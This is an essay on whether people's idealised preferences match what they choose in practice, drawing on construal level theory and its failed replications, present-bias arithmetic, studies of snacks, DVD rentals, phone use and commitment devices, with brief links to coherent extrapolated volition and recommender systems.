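# Whether people's idealised preferences match what they want in practice, and what follows for AI if they do not

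## Two ways of saying what a person wants

An idealised preference is what a person would want after some specified improvement, such as more knowledge, more time to think or more self-control. Moral philosophers use the idea to say what is good for someone, and some economists use it to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. In artificial intelligence (AI), it has been one answer since 2004 to the question of what a very powerful machine should aim at. None of these fields has settled how closely such preferences would match the desires people act on from day to day.

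Ruth, a hypothetical office worker, has a shelf of unread novels and an elderly father who lives twenty minutes away by car. If a friend asks her on Sunday how she would like to spend her weekday evenings, she sincerely says that she wants to read or visit her father. On Tuesday she picks up her phone at seven and is still on it at ten, and she does much the same on Wednesday.

Many real people resemble the fictional Ruth. Bishop, Sidoti and Anderson (2026), in *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*, report a survey of 9,750 US adults in which 53% said they spent too much time on their smartphones and 3% said too little. In the previous year, 45% had tried to cut back. Of those, a quarter said they had been extremely or very successful and about half said "somewhat". In YouGov's *For many Americans their smartphone is the last thing they see*, 46% of Americans agreed that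 they wasted too much time on their phones, yet 65% said they would find it easy to take a break if they wanted to. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some people must have said both.

### Choices and stated ideals

On Sunday Ruth thinks about her evenings in far mode, the way people think about things that are abstract or distant in time, place, person or likelihood. On Tuesday she is in near mode, thinking about something concrete and close at hand, as people do when they make a real, immediate choice. In *Near-Far Summary*, the economist Robin Hanson uses these labels for construal level theory, a psychological theory that people think more abstractly about more distant things. Trope and Liberman (2010) set out the four kinds of distance in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*. *Near far thinking* allows that the modes may be two ends of a scale, with feasible, safe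 acts at the near end and desirable, risky ones at the far end. So Ruth thinks of her father on Sunday and of the cold car and the traffic on Tuesday.

An economist who watched Ruth through the window would say that she prefers the phone. This is her revealed preference, which *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines as the tastes that make sense of a person's observed actions. *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) points out that relying on choices has real strengths, because choices record the priorities people settle on in the end, leave a trail that others can check, and don't require a person to be eloquent or introspective. Social media algorithms use the same method, inferring what users want from clicks, watch time and likes (*Compass*, 2026). A system that learned only from what Ruth does on Tuesdays would give her more of the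 same.

A revealed preference is only evidence, usually of a near-mode desire, meaning whatever moves a person in concrete choices, and it can mislead. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, notes that someone may choose one thing while preferring another because she wrongly believes the other is unavailable. If Ruth stays in because she wrongly thinks her father goes to bed at eight, her choice is poor evidence of how much she wants to see him. Hausman concludes that nobody can infer preferences from choices without information about the chooser's beliefs.

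Choices can also conflict with each other. Beshears and colleagues give an example with numbers that fits Ruth well. Suppose that getting up and driving to her father's costs her 4 units of effort, and that the good of having gone is worth 6 units and comes a little later. Suppose also that she counts whatever happens now in full and whatever happens later at half its value, however long the delay. On Sunday both the effort and the reward lie in the future, so she halves both:

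−(½ × 4) + (½ × 6) = +1

and she plans to go. At seven on Tuesday the effort has arrived and the reward has not:

−4 + (½ × 6) = −1

and she stays in. Economists call this pattern present bias. If Ruth could bind herself on Sunday, perhaps by promising to bring her father his dinner, she would reveal a preference for the visit. If she leaves the matter open until Tuesday, she reveals a preference for the phone. Her tastes are the same on both days, and only the date has moved. Beshears and colleagues say that revealed preferences cannot be a reliable guide to a person's true interests in a case like this one, since there are two sets of them and they disagree.

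Ruth's remarks on Sunday are a stated ideal, meaning what a person now says she wants or wants to be. They include a wish that the phone tempted her less, and philosophers call such a preference about one's own wants a second-order preference. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommendation systems cannot infer such preferences from behavioural data, and that a system meant to respect them could hardly avoid asking its users. That seems right about clicks and watch time but a little too strong about behaviour in general. YouGov found that a quarter of Americans have deleted apps that distracted them, and deleting an app gives at least a hint of what a person would like to want.

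### Idealised preferences

Ruth's stated ideal, what she says on Sunday, is a fact about her as she is now. Her idealised preference is the result of a procedure in which someone specifies an improvement, such as making her wiser, works out what she would be like after it, and asks what she would then want. Much of the confusion in this subject comes from treating the stated ideal as if it were the idealised preference.

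In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist Harsanyi usefully distinguishes a person's "actual preferences" from her "informed preferences". Her actual preferences include both the ones she shows by choosing and the ones she puts into words. Her informed preferences are the hypothetical ones she would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it, and Harsanyi stresses that nobody can observe them directly. By these definitions, Ruth's Sunday answer and her Tuesday choice both express actual preferences.

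The philosopher Peter Railton described a more demanding procedure in 1986, in a passage quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007). We imagine a version of an actual person, A, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination, full information about her own constitution, circumstances and history, and faultless reasoning about means. We then ask this version, A+, what she would want A to want if she were back in A's actual position. Views of this type are called ideal adviser theories, and they hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed, rational version of you would want for you as you are. It matters that A+ is asked what she would want for A rather than for herself, because Ruth+ presumably knows how every novel on the shelf ends and has little reason to read one, but she may well want Ruth to read them.

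Procedures like these can lead us to reject Ruth's answer on Sunday as readily as her choice on Tuesday. With full information, she might learn that her father finds midweek visits tiring, or that she has never much liked long novels and only talked herself into them because her friends admire them. Harsanyi also allows for cases like the novels. He calls a preference spurious when a person has adopted it because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, and he does not count it as a real preference.

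Ruth has no single idealised preference, either, until someone specifies which improvement is meant. More information alone may change very little. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* recalls John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass on various lawns. He accepts that the results are useless and that nobody is interested, but he still wants to count them. A procedure that only adds facts leaves his aim unchanged, while one that also altered his character might change it.

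Stated ideals are still useful evidence of what people want. Beshears and colleagues cite figures from 2002 showing that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year but then failed. They argue that an economist who ignored such reports would be trying to work out what people want without considering their own view. But they list self-reported preferences and informed preferences as separate kinds of evidence. Harsanyi also separates the two when he discusses drug addiction. If an addict says he wants to quit and seems serious, for instance because he seeks medical help, Harsanyi accepts this as the man's real preference. He accepts it as an informed preference only if he also assumes that the man reached it after carefully considering the relevant facts.

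The distinction came to matter for AI when Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated wishes where they agree, an idea now known as CEV. Extrapolating means working out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Such an AI would act on preferences that nobody had yet voiced and that people might not recognise as their own.

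Economists meet the same difficulty whenever they ask whether workers who save almost nothing are getting what they want. The difficulty is older and more central in moral philosophy. Sobel, in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, observes that the most influential theories that ground a person's good in her own wants have appealed to idealised wants rather than her actual ones. *On the limits of idealized values* explains one attraction of this approach, which is that it allows a person to be wrong about what she should value. That would be impossible if her actual wants settled the matter.

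### What it means for the two to converge

Suppose someone has carried out one of these procedures and knows what an idealised Ruth would want for Tuesday evening. The claim that this converges with Ruth's near-mode desire can mean more than one thing.

The idealised preference may be for the same option. By seven Ruth is tired. Most of her friends live in other cities, and she talks to them on her phone. A fully informed Ruth might tell her to stay on the sofa and stop feeling guilty.

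Idealisation may instead correct the means, so that the person prefers a different option for the same end. Suppose Ruth reaches for the phone to rest. If an hour with a novel would leave her more rested, an idealised Ruth prefers the novel, because she too wants to rest. Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Harsanyi's is Ron, who has pneumonia and wants a medicine that does nothing for his kind of infection. Each would normally change his mind on hearing the relevant fact. Yudkowsky remarks that the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the actual Fred that we skip the extrapolation and just say "Fred wants box B". That habit may be part of why people overlook the extrapolation in harder cases.

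The idealised preference may instead involve a change of ends, dropping something the person wanted for its own sake or adding something new. Suppose Ruth stays on the sofa partly because she enjoys watching strangers humiliate one another. An idealised Ruth would want her to lose that taste rather than find better ways to satisfy it. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred gives public-spirited reasons, but he actually hates Steve, and a Fred with less hatred would reject the desire and be horrified by his earlier self.

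Preferences fail to converge in the deep sense only when a person's ends change. If Ruth corrects only her means, she still gets what she was after, and probably more of it. But anyone who acts on a change in her ends gives her something she was not after, or withholds something she was. A long list of cases in which better-informed people choose differently therefore proves little about deep failures to converge until someone has separated the changes of ends from the corrections of means.

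The sorting takes some care because new facts can change ends as well as means. *On the limits of idealized values* describes a hypothetical man, Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. When he learns the truth, he stops caring in that way and so loses the end itself, though he had made no mistake about how to make a puppy happy.

Means also turn into ends over time. Harsanyi calls this transmutation, and his example is an engineering student who takes up mathematics for its usefulness and comes to love it. The change can also be harmful, as when people start to chase money or status for its own sake, against their own informed preferences. Ruth may have first picked up the phone to hear from her friends and now check it for the sake of checking. If an idealised Ruth would drop the checking and ring her friends instead, one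 observer could call that a better means to friendship and another the loss of an end. Much depends on how broadly they describe her end. Almost any difference counts as a correction of means if her end is "a good evening", but as a change of ends if it is "one more video".

Edelman suggests asking whether the person would gladly hand the activity to a clone, so long as she still got the results. Ruth would not send a clone to sit with her father, but she might send one to answer her messages.

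Whether people agree with each other is a separate question. Two people could keep all of their everyday ends through any amount of idealisation and still want incompatible things. CEV depends on agreement between people, which Yudkowsky calls coherence.

Ruth's case leaves several questions open. How much of her Sunday answer comes from distance alone, and would it change if her friend asked at seven on Tuesday? Do other people's choices fall as far short of their plans as hers do, and when they do, is the choice or the plan closer to what the person really wants? What does each step of idealisation add, and would the result lead back to desires like the ones she already acts on? We should be able to learn from people who have reflected long and seriously whether it changed their minds or brought their views closer together. We can also examine the records of AI systems that learn from what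 people choose and of those that developers aim at what people say they value. Developers or others must then decide what such a system should do when Ruth asks for the phone at seven on Tuesday.

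## How distance changes what people say they want

Ruth's answer changes between Sunday and Tuesday, although she learns nothing new about her father, her novels or the traffic. Construal level theory, from which Hanson took the idea of near and far modes, offers an explanation. Trope and Liberman argue in *Temporal Construal* (2003) that people picture distant events differently from close ones, and that this difference affects how much they want those events.

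A construal is a way of picturing something. A high-level construal keeps a few general features that seem essential, above all the purpose of an act. A low-level construal includes many particulars, such as the means, the setting and things that have little to do with the purpose. For example, a high-level construal of watching a film on television includes the film, and a low-level one also includes the adverts.

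Trope and Liberman claim that people value an event as they picture it, so the more distant the event, the more its general features count and the less its details do. "Helping another person" sounds better to most people than handing a dollar to a homeless stranger on the subway late at night, so the same act should appeal to them more when it is months away. Distance can also make an act less attractive, since "cheating" sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam paper to compare answers. Psychologists often describe the contrast as one between desirability, or how good the end would be, and feasibility, or how easy it would be to reach. People give more weight to desirability when an event is distant.

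Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that delay reduces the value of everything, though at different rates. One version of that view explains many of the same reversals without assuming that distance changes how people picture things. In this version, pleasures and discomforts that people feel strongly lose value faster with delay than benefits they judge with little emotion. People would then judge a distant meal mainly by how nourishing it is and tonight's dinner mainly by how it tastes.

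Trope and Liberman think that people's habit of thinking abstractly about the distant future starts out as a sensible one. People usually know few details about a distant event and can often put off deciding until they know more, so they begin with their general aims. In time they come to associate distance with abstraction, and they keep thinking abstractly about distant events even when they have all the details and can't change their decision later. Trope and Liberman expected the same to hold for events that are far away, happen to other people or are unlikely.

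If they are right, Ruth's Sunday answer is a poor stand-in for her idealised preference. Most procedures for idealising a preference give the person more information, but a person in far mode neglects information she already has. Ruth may also be too sure of herself. Thinking about details usually makes people less confident in their forecasts, so Trope and Liberman expect people to be more overconfident about the distant future.

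Abstract thinking might still help Ruth carry out her plan. Fujita and colleagues argued in 2006 that people control themselves better when they think abstractly. Later work supported this only when people had to keep their goal in mind unaided. When something around them reminded them of the goal, concrete thinking could even help. Ruth might do better with a note stuck to her phone than by thinking abstractly about family.

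### Advising and choosing

People often recommend a bolder course to a friend than they would take themselves. In *Idealistic Advice and Pragmatic Choice* (2012), Danziger, Montal and Barkan attributed this to the adviser's greater distance from the problem. They asked 156 undergraduates about a biology graduate who has always wanted to be a doctor and has just been offered both a place at medical school and a well-paid job at a drug company. When students imagined themselves in this position, 43% chose medical school, but 69% recommended it when advising someone called Ben.

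Danziger and colleagues then tried to change how the advisers were thinking. Before giving advice, one group answered a series of questions about how to stay healthy, which were meant to make them think concretely. In this group, 45% recommended medical school. Another group answered questions about why health matters, and 68% of them recommended it. That was about the same as with no exercise, as we would expect if advisers were already thinking abstractly. In a separate experiment with 81 students, 54% of advisers who first imagined what they themselves would do in Ben's place recommended medical school, compared with 75% of those who first imagined what they would advise.

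One result from Danziger and colleagues fits the theory less well. They asked 130 students to list reasons for and against volunteering with a charity. Advisers listed more reasons in favour than choosers did, an average of 3.1 compared with 2.6, but both groups listed about 2.3 reasons against. Distance apparently did not make the advisers overlook the obstacles, and they recommended volunteering anyway.

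The gap was largest when the request was real. Eighty-three students each played an online guessing game with another player, who was secretly working for the researchers. During the game, she mentioned that a doctoral student needed unpaid volunteers for experiments. She asked some students whether they would take part and others whether she should. Everyone asked for advice told her to volunteer, but only 36% of those asked to take part agreed. The advisers recommended an average of 44 minutes on an evening the following week, while the other students offered an average of 6.

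When the sessions were about three months away, choosers offered 27 minutes. Danziger and colleagues attribute the increase to distance. However, they had also told these students that they would be put on a waiting list and would very probably never have to come. People can easily offer more time when they probably won't have to give it, however they picture the event. Advisers are always in a similar position, since they are offering someone else's time.

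Some of these findings are also statistically fragile. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and researchers conventionally look for a value below .05. The medical school experiment had about forty people in each group, and its four main comparisons had p-values from .018 to .037. The experiment in which advisers imagined their own choice had a p-value of .045. Real effects usually produce much smaller values when studies are large enough to detect them. The volunteering experiments did, so I trust the evidence for a gap between advice and choice more than the evidence that abstraction causes it.

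### Larger tests of the theory

Until recently, the published evidence looked strong. Soderberg and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of psychological distance on abstraction*, pooled 267 experiments from 106 papers and found a reliable, medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, and another on the judgements and choices that should follow from it. But if journals mostly publish successful experiments, a pooled average will be too high.

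Critics tried to correct for this. In *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022), the statistics blog Replication Index concluded that the literature contained no credible evidence for the theory. It also predicted that a large replication then in preparation would find an effect smaller than 0.2 on the scale psychologists call d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. Maier and colleagues reanalysed Soderberg's data in 2024 and put the effect of distance on abstraction near zero, but Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that the statistical method they used can pull a real effect towards zero.

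The large replication, CLIMR, avoided the problem by collecting new data. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, which covers 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants, most of them young women. Each participant imagined a set of everyday acts in either a near or a far version and picked one of two descriptions for each act. For locking a door, the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". Each participant's score was the number of abstract descriptions they picked.

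The laboratories closely repeated two well-known experiments on distance in time and space, which had only 32 and 68 participants. They adapted the same designs for the other two kinds of distance.

| Kind of distance | Near and far versions | Original effect (d) | CLIMR effect (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.003 to 0.16 |
| Space | New home nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 | −0.03 to 0.11 |
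| Likelihood | 95% or 5% chance that a friend will move house | No direct original | 0.03 | −0.05 to 0.11 |
| Between people | Someone similar or dissimilar to oneself | No direct original | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.19 |

Only time had an effect in the predicted direction that the researchers could distinguish from zero, and it was tiny. People who imagined doing things tomorrow picked 9.09 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined next year picked 9.41. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 4, so

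d = (9.41 − 9.09) / 4 = 0.08

If we picked one person at random from each group, the one thinking about next year would be the more abstract of the two in roughly 52% of pairs with an effect of this size, and in roughly 74% with the original effect.

The result for people was the opposite of the prediction because the abstract descriptions on the form mostly sound nicer than the concrete ones, and participants chose nicer descriptions for people like themselves. Once Calderon and colleagues allowed for this, the effect disappeared.

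CLIMR's results also cast doubt on the older experiments, half of which had 70 participants or fewer. A study would need about 4,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one CLIMR found for time. If the true effect is anywhere near that size, much of the earlier success must be due to luck or selective reporting. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a separate project's report to a conference on improving psychological research, found that 19 of 20 randomly sampled studies failed to replicate when repeated with samples two and a half times as large as the originals.

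Defenders of the theory replied in a published commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that CLIMR included many inattentive participants and non-native speakers of the study's language. They also criticise the translations and call some of the manipulations of distance weak or confusing. They reanalysed some of the data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of time on abstraction.

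Calderon and colleagues addressed part of this with CLIMR's own data. When they left out the 17% of participants who had misunderstood the instructions, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. They found no sign that the effects varied by country or language. But their form covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why and how people do things, and they accept that researchers need better measures. A small effect of time may well be real, but the evidence for the other three kinds of distance now looks weak.

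### If the effects are small

CLIMR tested whether distance makes people think more abstractly. It did not test whether distance changes what they prefer or choose, so people's answers could still change with distance for other reasons. Advisers don't bear the downsides of what they recommend or feel the chooser's fear or embarrassment. Present bias could reverse Ruth's plan even if she pictured the visit the same way on both days. Still, the experiments on preferences come largely from the same literature as those on abstraction, and they need large replications of their own.

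The difference between abstract and concrete thinking also holds up. When researchers directly asked people to imagine events in more abstract or concrete terms, scores on the same form changed a lot (d = 1.42). So the wording of a question may matter more than the date. Ruth's friend asked how she would like to spend her weekday evenings, which invites a general answer whichever day he asks. If he had asked on Sunday what time she would set off on Tuesday, and whether she would eat first, she might have been less sure about going.

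This suggests that if Ruth's friend asked her the same general question at seven on Tuesday, the change of date alone would probably make her think only slightly more concretely. She might well give the same answer and stay on the sofa.

### Hanson's broader distinction

In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson builds a much broader account on construal level theory, in which any feature of a situation, near or far, tends to bring to mind others of the same kind. Near mode, in this account, is for doing things, while far mode is for talking about them and making a good impression. Hanson credits far thinking with the flexibility and self-control that make civilisation possible, but also calls far minds "more deluded and hypocritical".

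On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson presents work by Frimer, Schaefer and Oakes (2014) as confirmation that people are idealistic in far mode and selfish in near mode. Frimer and colleagues asked people about their goals in two ways. When people rated the importance of goals on a list, they appeared to care about helping others as much as themselves, but when they described their goals in their own words, most of what they described would benefit themselves. The difference appeared in both individualist and collectivist cultures but was larger in individualist ones.

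In a second study, other participants played either a very selfish or a very public-spirited person. The ratings of people answering as themselves resembled those of the public-spirited characters, but their descriptions resembled those of the selfish ones. In a third study, participants said the goals in their descriptions were more realistic and the goals in their ratings more idealistic. Their descriptions became more moral when the researchers asked them to think idealistically, and their ratings became more selfish when the researchers asked them to be realistic.

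These findings are consistent with Hanson's view but don't test it. Frimer and colleagues explain them by a difference between the self that other people watch, which has a reputation to protect, and the self that gets things done. A list also differs from an open question in ways unrelated to distance. It presents moral goals that people might not have thought of, and few people will mark kindness as unimportant. Both formats record only what people say, so they don't show whether people who describe selfish goals make selfish choices.

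Hanson also ties far mode to ideals more closely than Trope and Liberman's theory does. In their theory, distance gives more weight to whatever is central to an event, whether or not it is noble. If Ruth thinks about a party next summer, the theory predicts that she will think about the fun and forget the taxi fare. That would make the party more tempting without making her more idealistic.

The rule that far features bring other far features to mind also needs its own evidence. Trope and Liberman's 2010 review reported that thinking of an event as distant in one respect leads people to think of it as distant in others. CLIMR did not test that claim, but it found little sign that the four kinds of distance share an effect on abstraction, which was supposed to be what they had in common. Near and far are still useful names for the situations in which Ruth gives her two answers, whatever explains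 why the answers differ.

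## How far choices depart from plans and ideals

Ruth's friend won't hold her to the answer she gives on Sunday. In a stricter test, some researchers ask people to choose in advance something they will really receive, and compare this with what people choose on the spot. An advance choice is better evidence of what a person plans than a remark to a friend, but it is not an idealised preference, because nobody has made the chooser wiser or better informed.

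*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) compared the films people chose for the same evening with those they chose for later dates. People chose from 24 videos, some light, such as *Four Weddings and a Funeral*, and some serious, such as *Schindler's List*. According to Laibson's 2010 lecture *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, 66% picked a light film for the same evening, 37% for the following Wednesday, and 29% for the Wednesday after that.

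Good intentions may not explain the whole shift. Read and colleagues also found that people who choose several films at once pick a more varied set than people who choose one at a time. Someone who has just chosen a comedy for tonight may want a serious film next week simply for variety.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, avoided that problem by offering each person a single snack. They asked 200 people at work in Amsterdam to choose a free snack, to be delivered a week later, from apples, bananas, crisps, nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. When the researchers returned, they asked each person what they would like right now, without mentioning the earlier choice. They timed each visit for either just after lunch, when most people would be full, or late afternoon, when most would be hungry.

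| Time of advance choice | Time of eating, a week later | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack | Of the others, switched to fruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% | 8% |
| Late afternoon | After lunch | 56% | 69% | 0% |
| After lunch | Late afternoon | 44% | 82% | 7% |
| Late afternoon | Late afternoon | 22% | 82% | 5% |

Across the four groups, about half the workers planned to have fruit, but about seven in ten of those took something else. Only about one in twenty of the workers who had not planned to have fruit switched to it. Overall, roughly one worker in six ate an apple or a banana.

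The workers in the bottom row were about as hungry when they planned as when they ate, yet most of the few who had planned on fruit still switched, so a failure to foresee hunger can't explain every switch. Read and van Leeuwen compare these workers to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. Such people know how strong the desire is because they are feeling it, but they ask their future selves for more self-control than they are willing to show now.

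The table also gives a reason not to treat the plans as pure expressions of an ideal. Among people who would be eating after lunch, 74% of those who had just had lunch when they planned chose fruit, compared with only 56% of those who were hungry. Hunger at the time of planning affected the plan, even though it has no bearing on what would be good to eat next week.

Switching was also unusually easy. When some workers felt they ought to take the snack they had first chosen, the researchers told them they could have anything they liked. The choice mattered little too, since one chocolate bar does hardly any harm. So these figures describe what people do when nothing holds them to a plan and not much depends on it.

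### The arithmetic of present bias

Economists usually explain such reversals with the present bias that kept Ruth on the sofa. In its simplest form, with no other discounting, the formula is

value at the time of choosing = benefit now + (β × benefit later)

where β (beta) is a number no greater than 1. The smaller it is, the more extra weight the present gets. Ruth's sums used a β of one half.

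Suppose that someone has a β of 0.6. A serious film would give her 1 unit of enjoyment tonight and 5 units later, because she would remember it and be glad to have seen it. A light film would give her 4 units tonight and 1 later. If she chooses tonight, the values are

serious: 1 + (0.6 × 5) = 4.0

light: 4 + (0.6 × 1) = 4.6

and she watches the light film. If she chooses a week ahead, all the enjoyment lies in the future, so β applies to everything:

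serious: 0.6 × (1 + 5) = 3.6

light: 0.6 × (4 + 1) = 3.0

and she orders the serious one.

The serious film gives her 3 fewer units of enjoyment on the night and 4 more later. A week ahead, she compares 4 with 3 and plans to watch it. On the night, she multiplies the later benefit by 0.6, so she compares 2.4 with 3 and changes her mind. If the later benefit had been 6 units, she would have compared 3.6 with 3 and kept to her plan. So present bias overturns plans only when the immediate sacrifice is fairly large compared with the later benefit.

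The formula doesn't show which of her two choices reflects her true preference. If the extra weight on tonight is a mistake, we should add up the enjoyment without it, which gives 6 for the serious film and 5 for the light one, so her plan was right. But she may care more about the present and see nothing wrong with that. A commenter on *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*, a blog post about acting against one's own long-term interests, points out that a person can wholeheartedly endorse a bias towards the near term. She would then be imprudent without acting against her own judgement.

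She may also have been wrong about the serious film. If it will bring her only 3 units later, its total is 4 and the light film's is still 5, so her plan was the mistake. In all three cases, an observer would see her order one film and watch the other. Read and colleagues end their paper by asking which way of choosing comes closer to what people "really" want.

Only the weights change in a reversal of this kind, so her ends stay the same, and she is not correcting her means either unless she misjudged the film.

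### Films and phones at home

Laboratory choices may exaggerate or hide the gap, so it helps to look at what people do at home. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) uses four months of records from Quickflix, an Australian company that posted DVDs to its subscribers, covering 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals. Customers kept a ranked list of films they wanted, had three at home at a time and paid no late fees. They were therefore choosing for later when they added a film to the list, and for that night when they picked one of the DVDs they had at home.

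Volunteers rated 500 of the films on how much people should watch them and how much they would want to. Milkman and colleagues subtracted the second rating from the first, then used genre, age and other features to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. They expected customers to put off watching films with higher scores.

Customers kept higher-scoring films longer, but only slightly. When a film's score was one standard deviation higher, the same customer kept it 2% longer, or about six hours on top of the average 12 days. Even for two films near opposite extremes, the model predicts a modest difference: a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

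Customers also sometimes returned films in a different order from the one in which they had rented them. They did this slightly more often when they had rented the worthier film first (13.3% of pairs) than when they had rented the lighter film first (11.3%), but in most pairs they kept to the original order.

These figures probably understate the effect. In some pairs, the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived, so they couldn't have reversed the order. The features used to score the films also explained only 44% of the variation in the volunteers' average ratings, and such rough scores tend to make a real effect look smaller. Still, when Milkman and colleagues analysed customers individually, only 55% kept worthier films longer. The other 45% did the opposite, but each customer had only about 26 rentals, so many of these individual results must be noise.

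Milkman and colleagues argue against the explanation that customers sensibly keep documentaries longer because they are rarely in the mood for one but value having it there when they are. The difference in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which the researchers would not expect if the delay were sensible. Customers did not reduce the difference by ordering fewer serious films. Their behaviour moved towards their plans, which is some evidence that they regarded the delay as a failing.

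In a separate survey of 121 people who had watched films out of order in this way, 64.5% said the lighter film had appealed to them more when they were choosing. But 31.4% said they had been keeping the serious one for the right mood, so it would be wrong to count everyone in the survey as having failed to do what they wanted.

Experience does not always bring people's choices closer to their plans. Laibson describes research on Americans who receive food stamps once a month, whose calorie intake falls by 10 to 15% between one payment and the next. The researchers found no sign that households learned to spread their food more evenly.

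The gap is much larger for phones than for DVDs. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which some people could limit their own future screen time. According to REDEF's *Economists know how to break your phone addiction*, they spent 22 minutes a day less on the services concerned over 12 weeks. In another part of the experiment, the researchers temporarily paid people to use social media less. Use stayed lower after the payments stopped, which suggests that using social media makes people want it more later.

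Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model of habit and self-control to these results. They concluded that people would not choose 31% of their social media use, or about 48 minutes a day, in advance. Unlike the 22-minute figure, this estimate depends on assumptions about how habits form and how well people foresee them. These figures imply that the average user spends about two and a half hours a day on social media and would have chosen more than an hour and a half of it in advance, so most use matches people's plans even though companies tune their feeds to hold attention.

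The experiment also gives a little evidence of how people felt afterwards. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* says participants reported being less likely to lose sleep over their phones or use them to procrastinate. Neither Read and van Leeuwen nor Milkman and colleagues measured later satisfaction, so we don't know whether the Amsterdam workers regretted the chocolate. In a policy brief with the same title as their paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) recommend that policymakers consider ways to help users act on their "long-run preferences". The participants' reports give this advice some support, but the advice also assumes that long-run preferences are the ones that count.

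### Paying to keep a plan

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it expensive, difficult or impossible for a person to abandon a plan later. An alcoholic who moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol is using one. People who accept such devices, especially if they pay for them, presumably really want their plans enforced. Laibson collects results from several trials in which researchers offered people such devices.

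| Offer | What the person gives up or risks | How many accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlines that proofreaders set for themselves | $1 for each day late | 37 of 51 people (73%) |
| A wage contract with a daily production target | Half the day's pay if output falls short | 39% of the time |
| A bank account that commits the client to saving | Free use of the money | 28.4% of clients |
| A deposit that smokers get back if they pass a nicotine test after six months | The whole deposit | 11% of smokers |

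The wage contract is the most surprising of these, because it could never pay a worker more than the ordinary contract and might pay much less. Workers signed it about two times in five, although a worker who didn't care about sticking to a plan would have no reason to.

People also pay for commitment through purchases that aren't labelled that way. Laibson cites evidence that shoppers buy tempting foods in small packets and forgo the discount on large ones. In another study, gym members paid an average of $75 a month and went four times, about $19 a visit, when they could have paid $10 at the door. Some may have bought the membership to push themselves into going. Others probably expected to go more often, so we can't treat the whole extra $35 a month as payment for commitment.

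Most people declined three of the four offers in the table. The smokers' deposit had the lowest take-up, although many smokers say they want to quit. Low demand may mean that people don't much want their plans enforced, but there are other explanations. A poor client may need to reach her savings in an emergency. A smoker may expect to fail and lose the deposit, or may not see that he needs help. Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. And some people rely on private resolutions. The psychologist George Ainslie, whose theory *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics* describes, argues that a resolution is easier to keep when it draws a clear line that the person can't pretend not to have crossed. Someone with a rule like "no phone at dinner" may not need to buy outside enforcement.

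Whether people want to be bound also depends on when they are asked. Workers were 11 percentage points more likely to choose the wage contract the evening before than when work was about to start. So offering people a commitment isn't a neutral way to decide between the plan and the choice.

After a year, average savings had risen by 81% among the bank's clients who received the offer, relative to those who did not. Smokers who were offered a deposit were only 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months, though the effect lasted in surprise tests at a year. If the offer helped only the 11% who accepted it, it produced about 27 extra successes for every hundred of them. That would be a large effect for a stop-smoking programme, but many of the smokers who accepted would still have got no benefit from the deposit.

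The proofreaders who set their own deadlines earned $13 on average, compared with $5 for those who had only a final deadline and $20 for those to whom the researchers gave evenly spaced deadlines. Many people evidently wanted some discipline but imposed too little on themselves.

### Where plans and choices mostly agree

Choices about money are less clear evidence of present bias than they once seemed. When the economist Richard Thaler asked people in 1981 how much they would want in a month instead of $15 today, a typical answer was $20, which implies an interest rate of 345% a year. For a delay of ten years the answer was $100, which implies only 19%. But the money was hypothetical, and Laibson lists several other reasons to distrust such answers, including that people may doubt they would ever receive the later payment.

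A direct test did not find the gap between plans and choices that present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards, would produce. The Psychologist describes a study in which Read's team asked 201 Americans to choose between $20 in three weeks and $21 in five weeks, then asked them again three weeks later, when the $20 was available at once. Present bias should have led many people to switch to the $20, but just as many switched to the $21, and people chose the $20 slightly less often once it was immediate.

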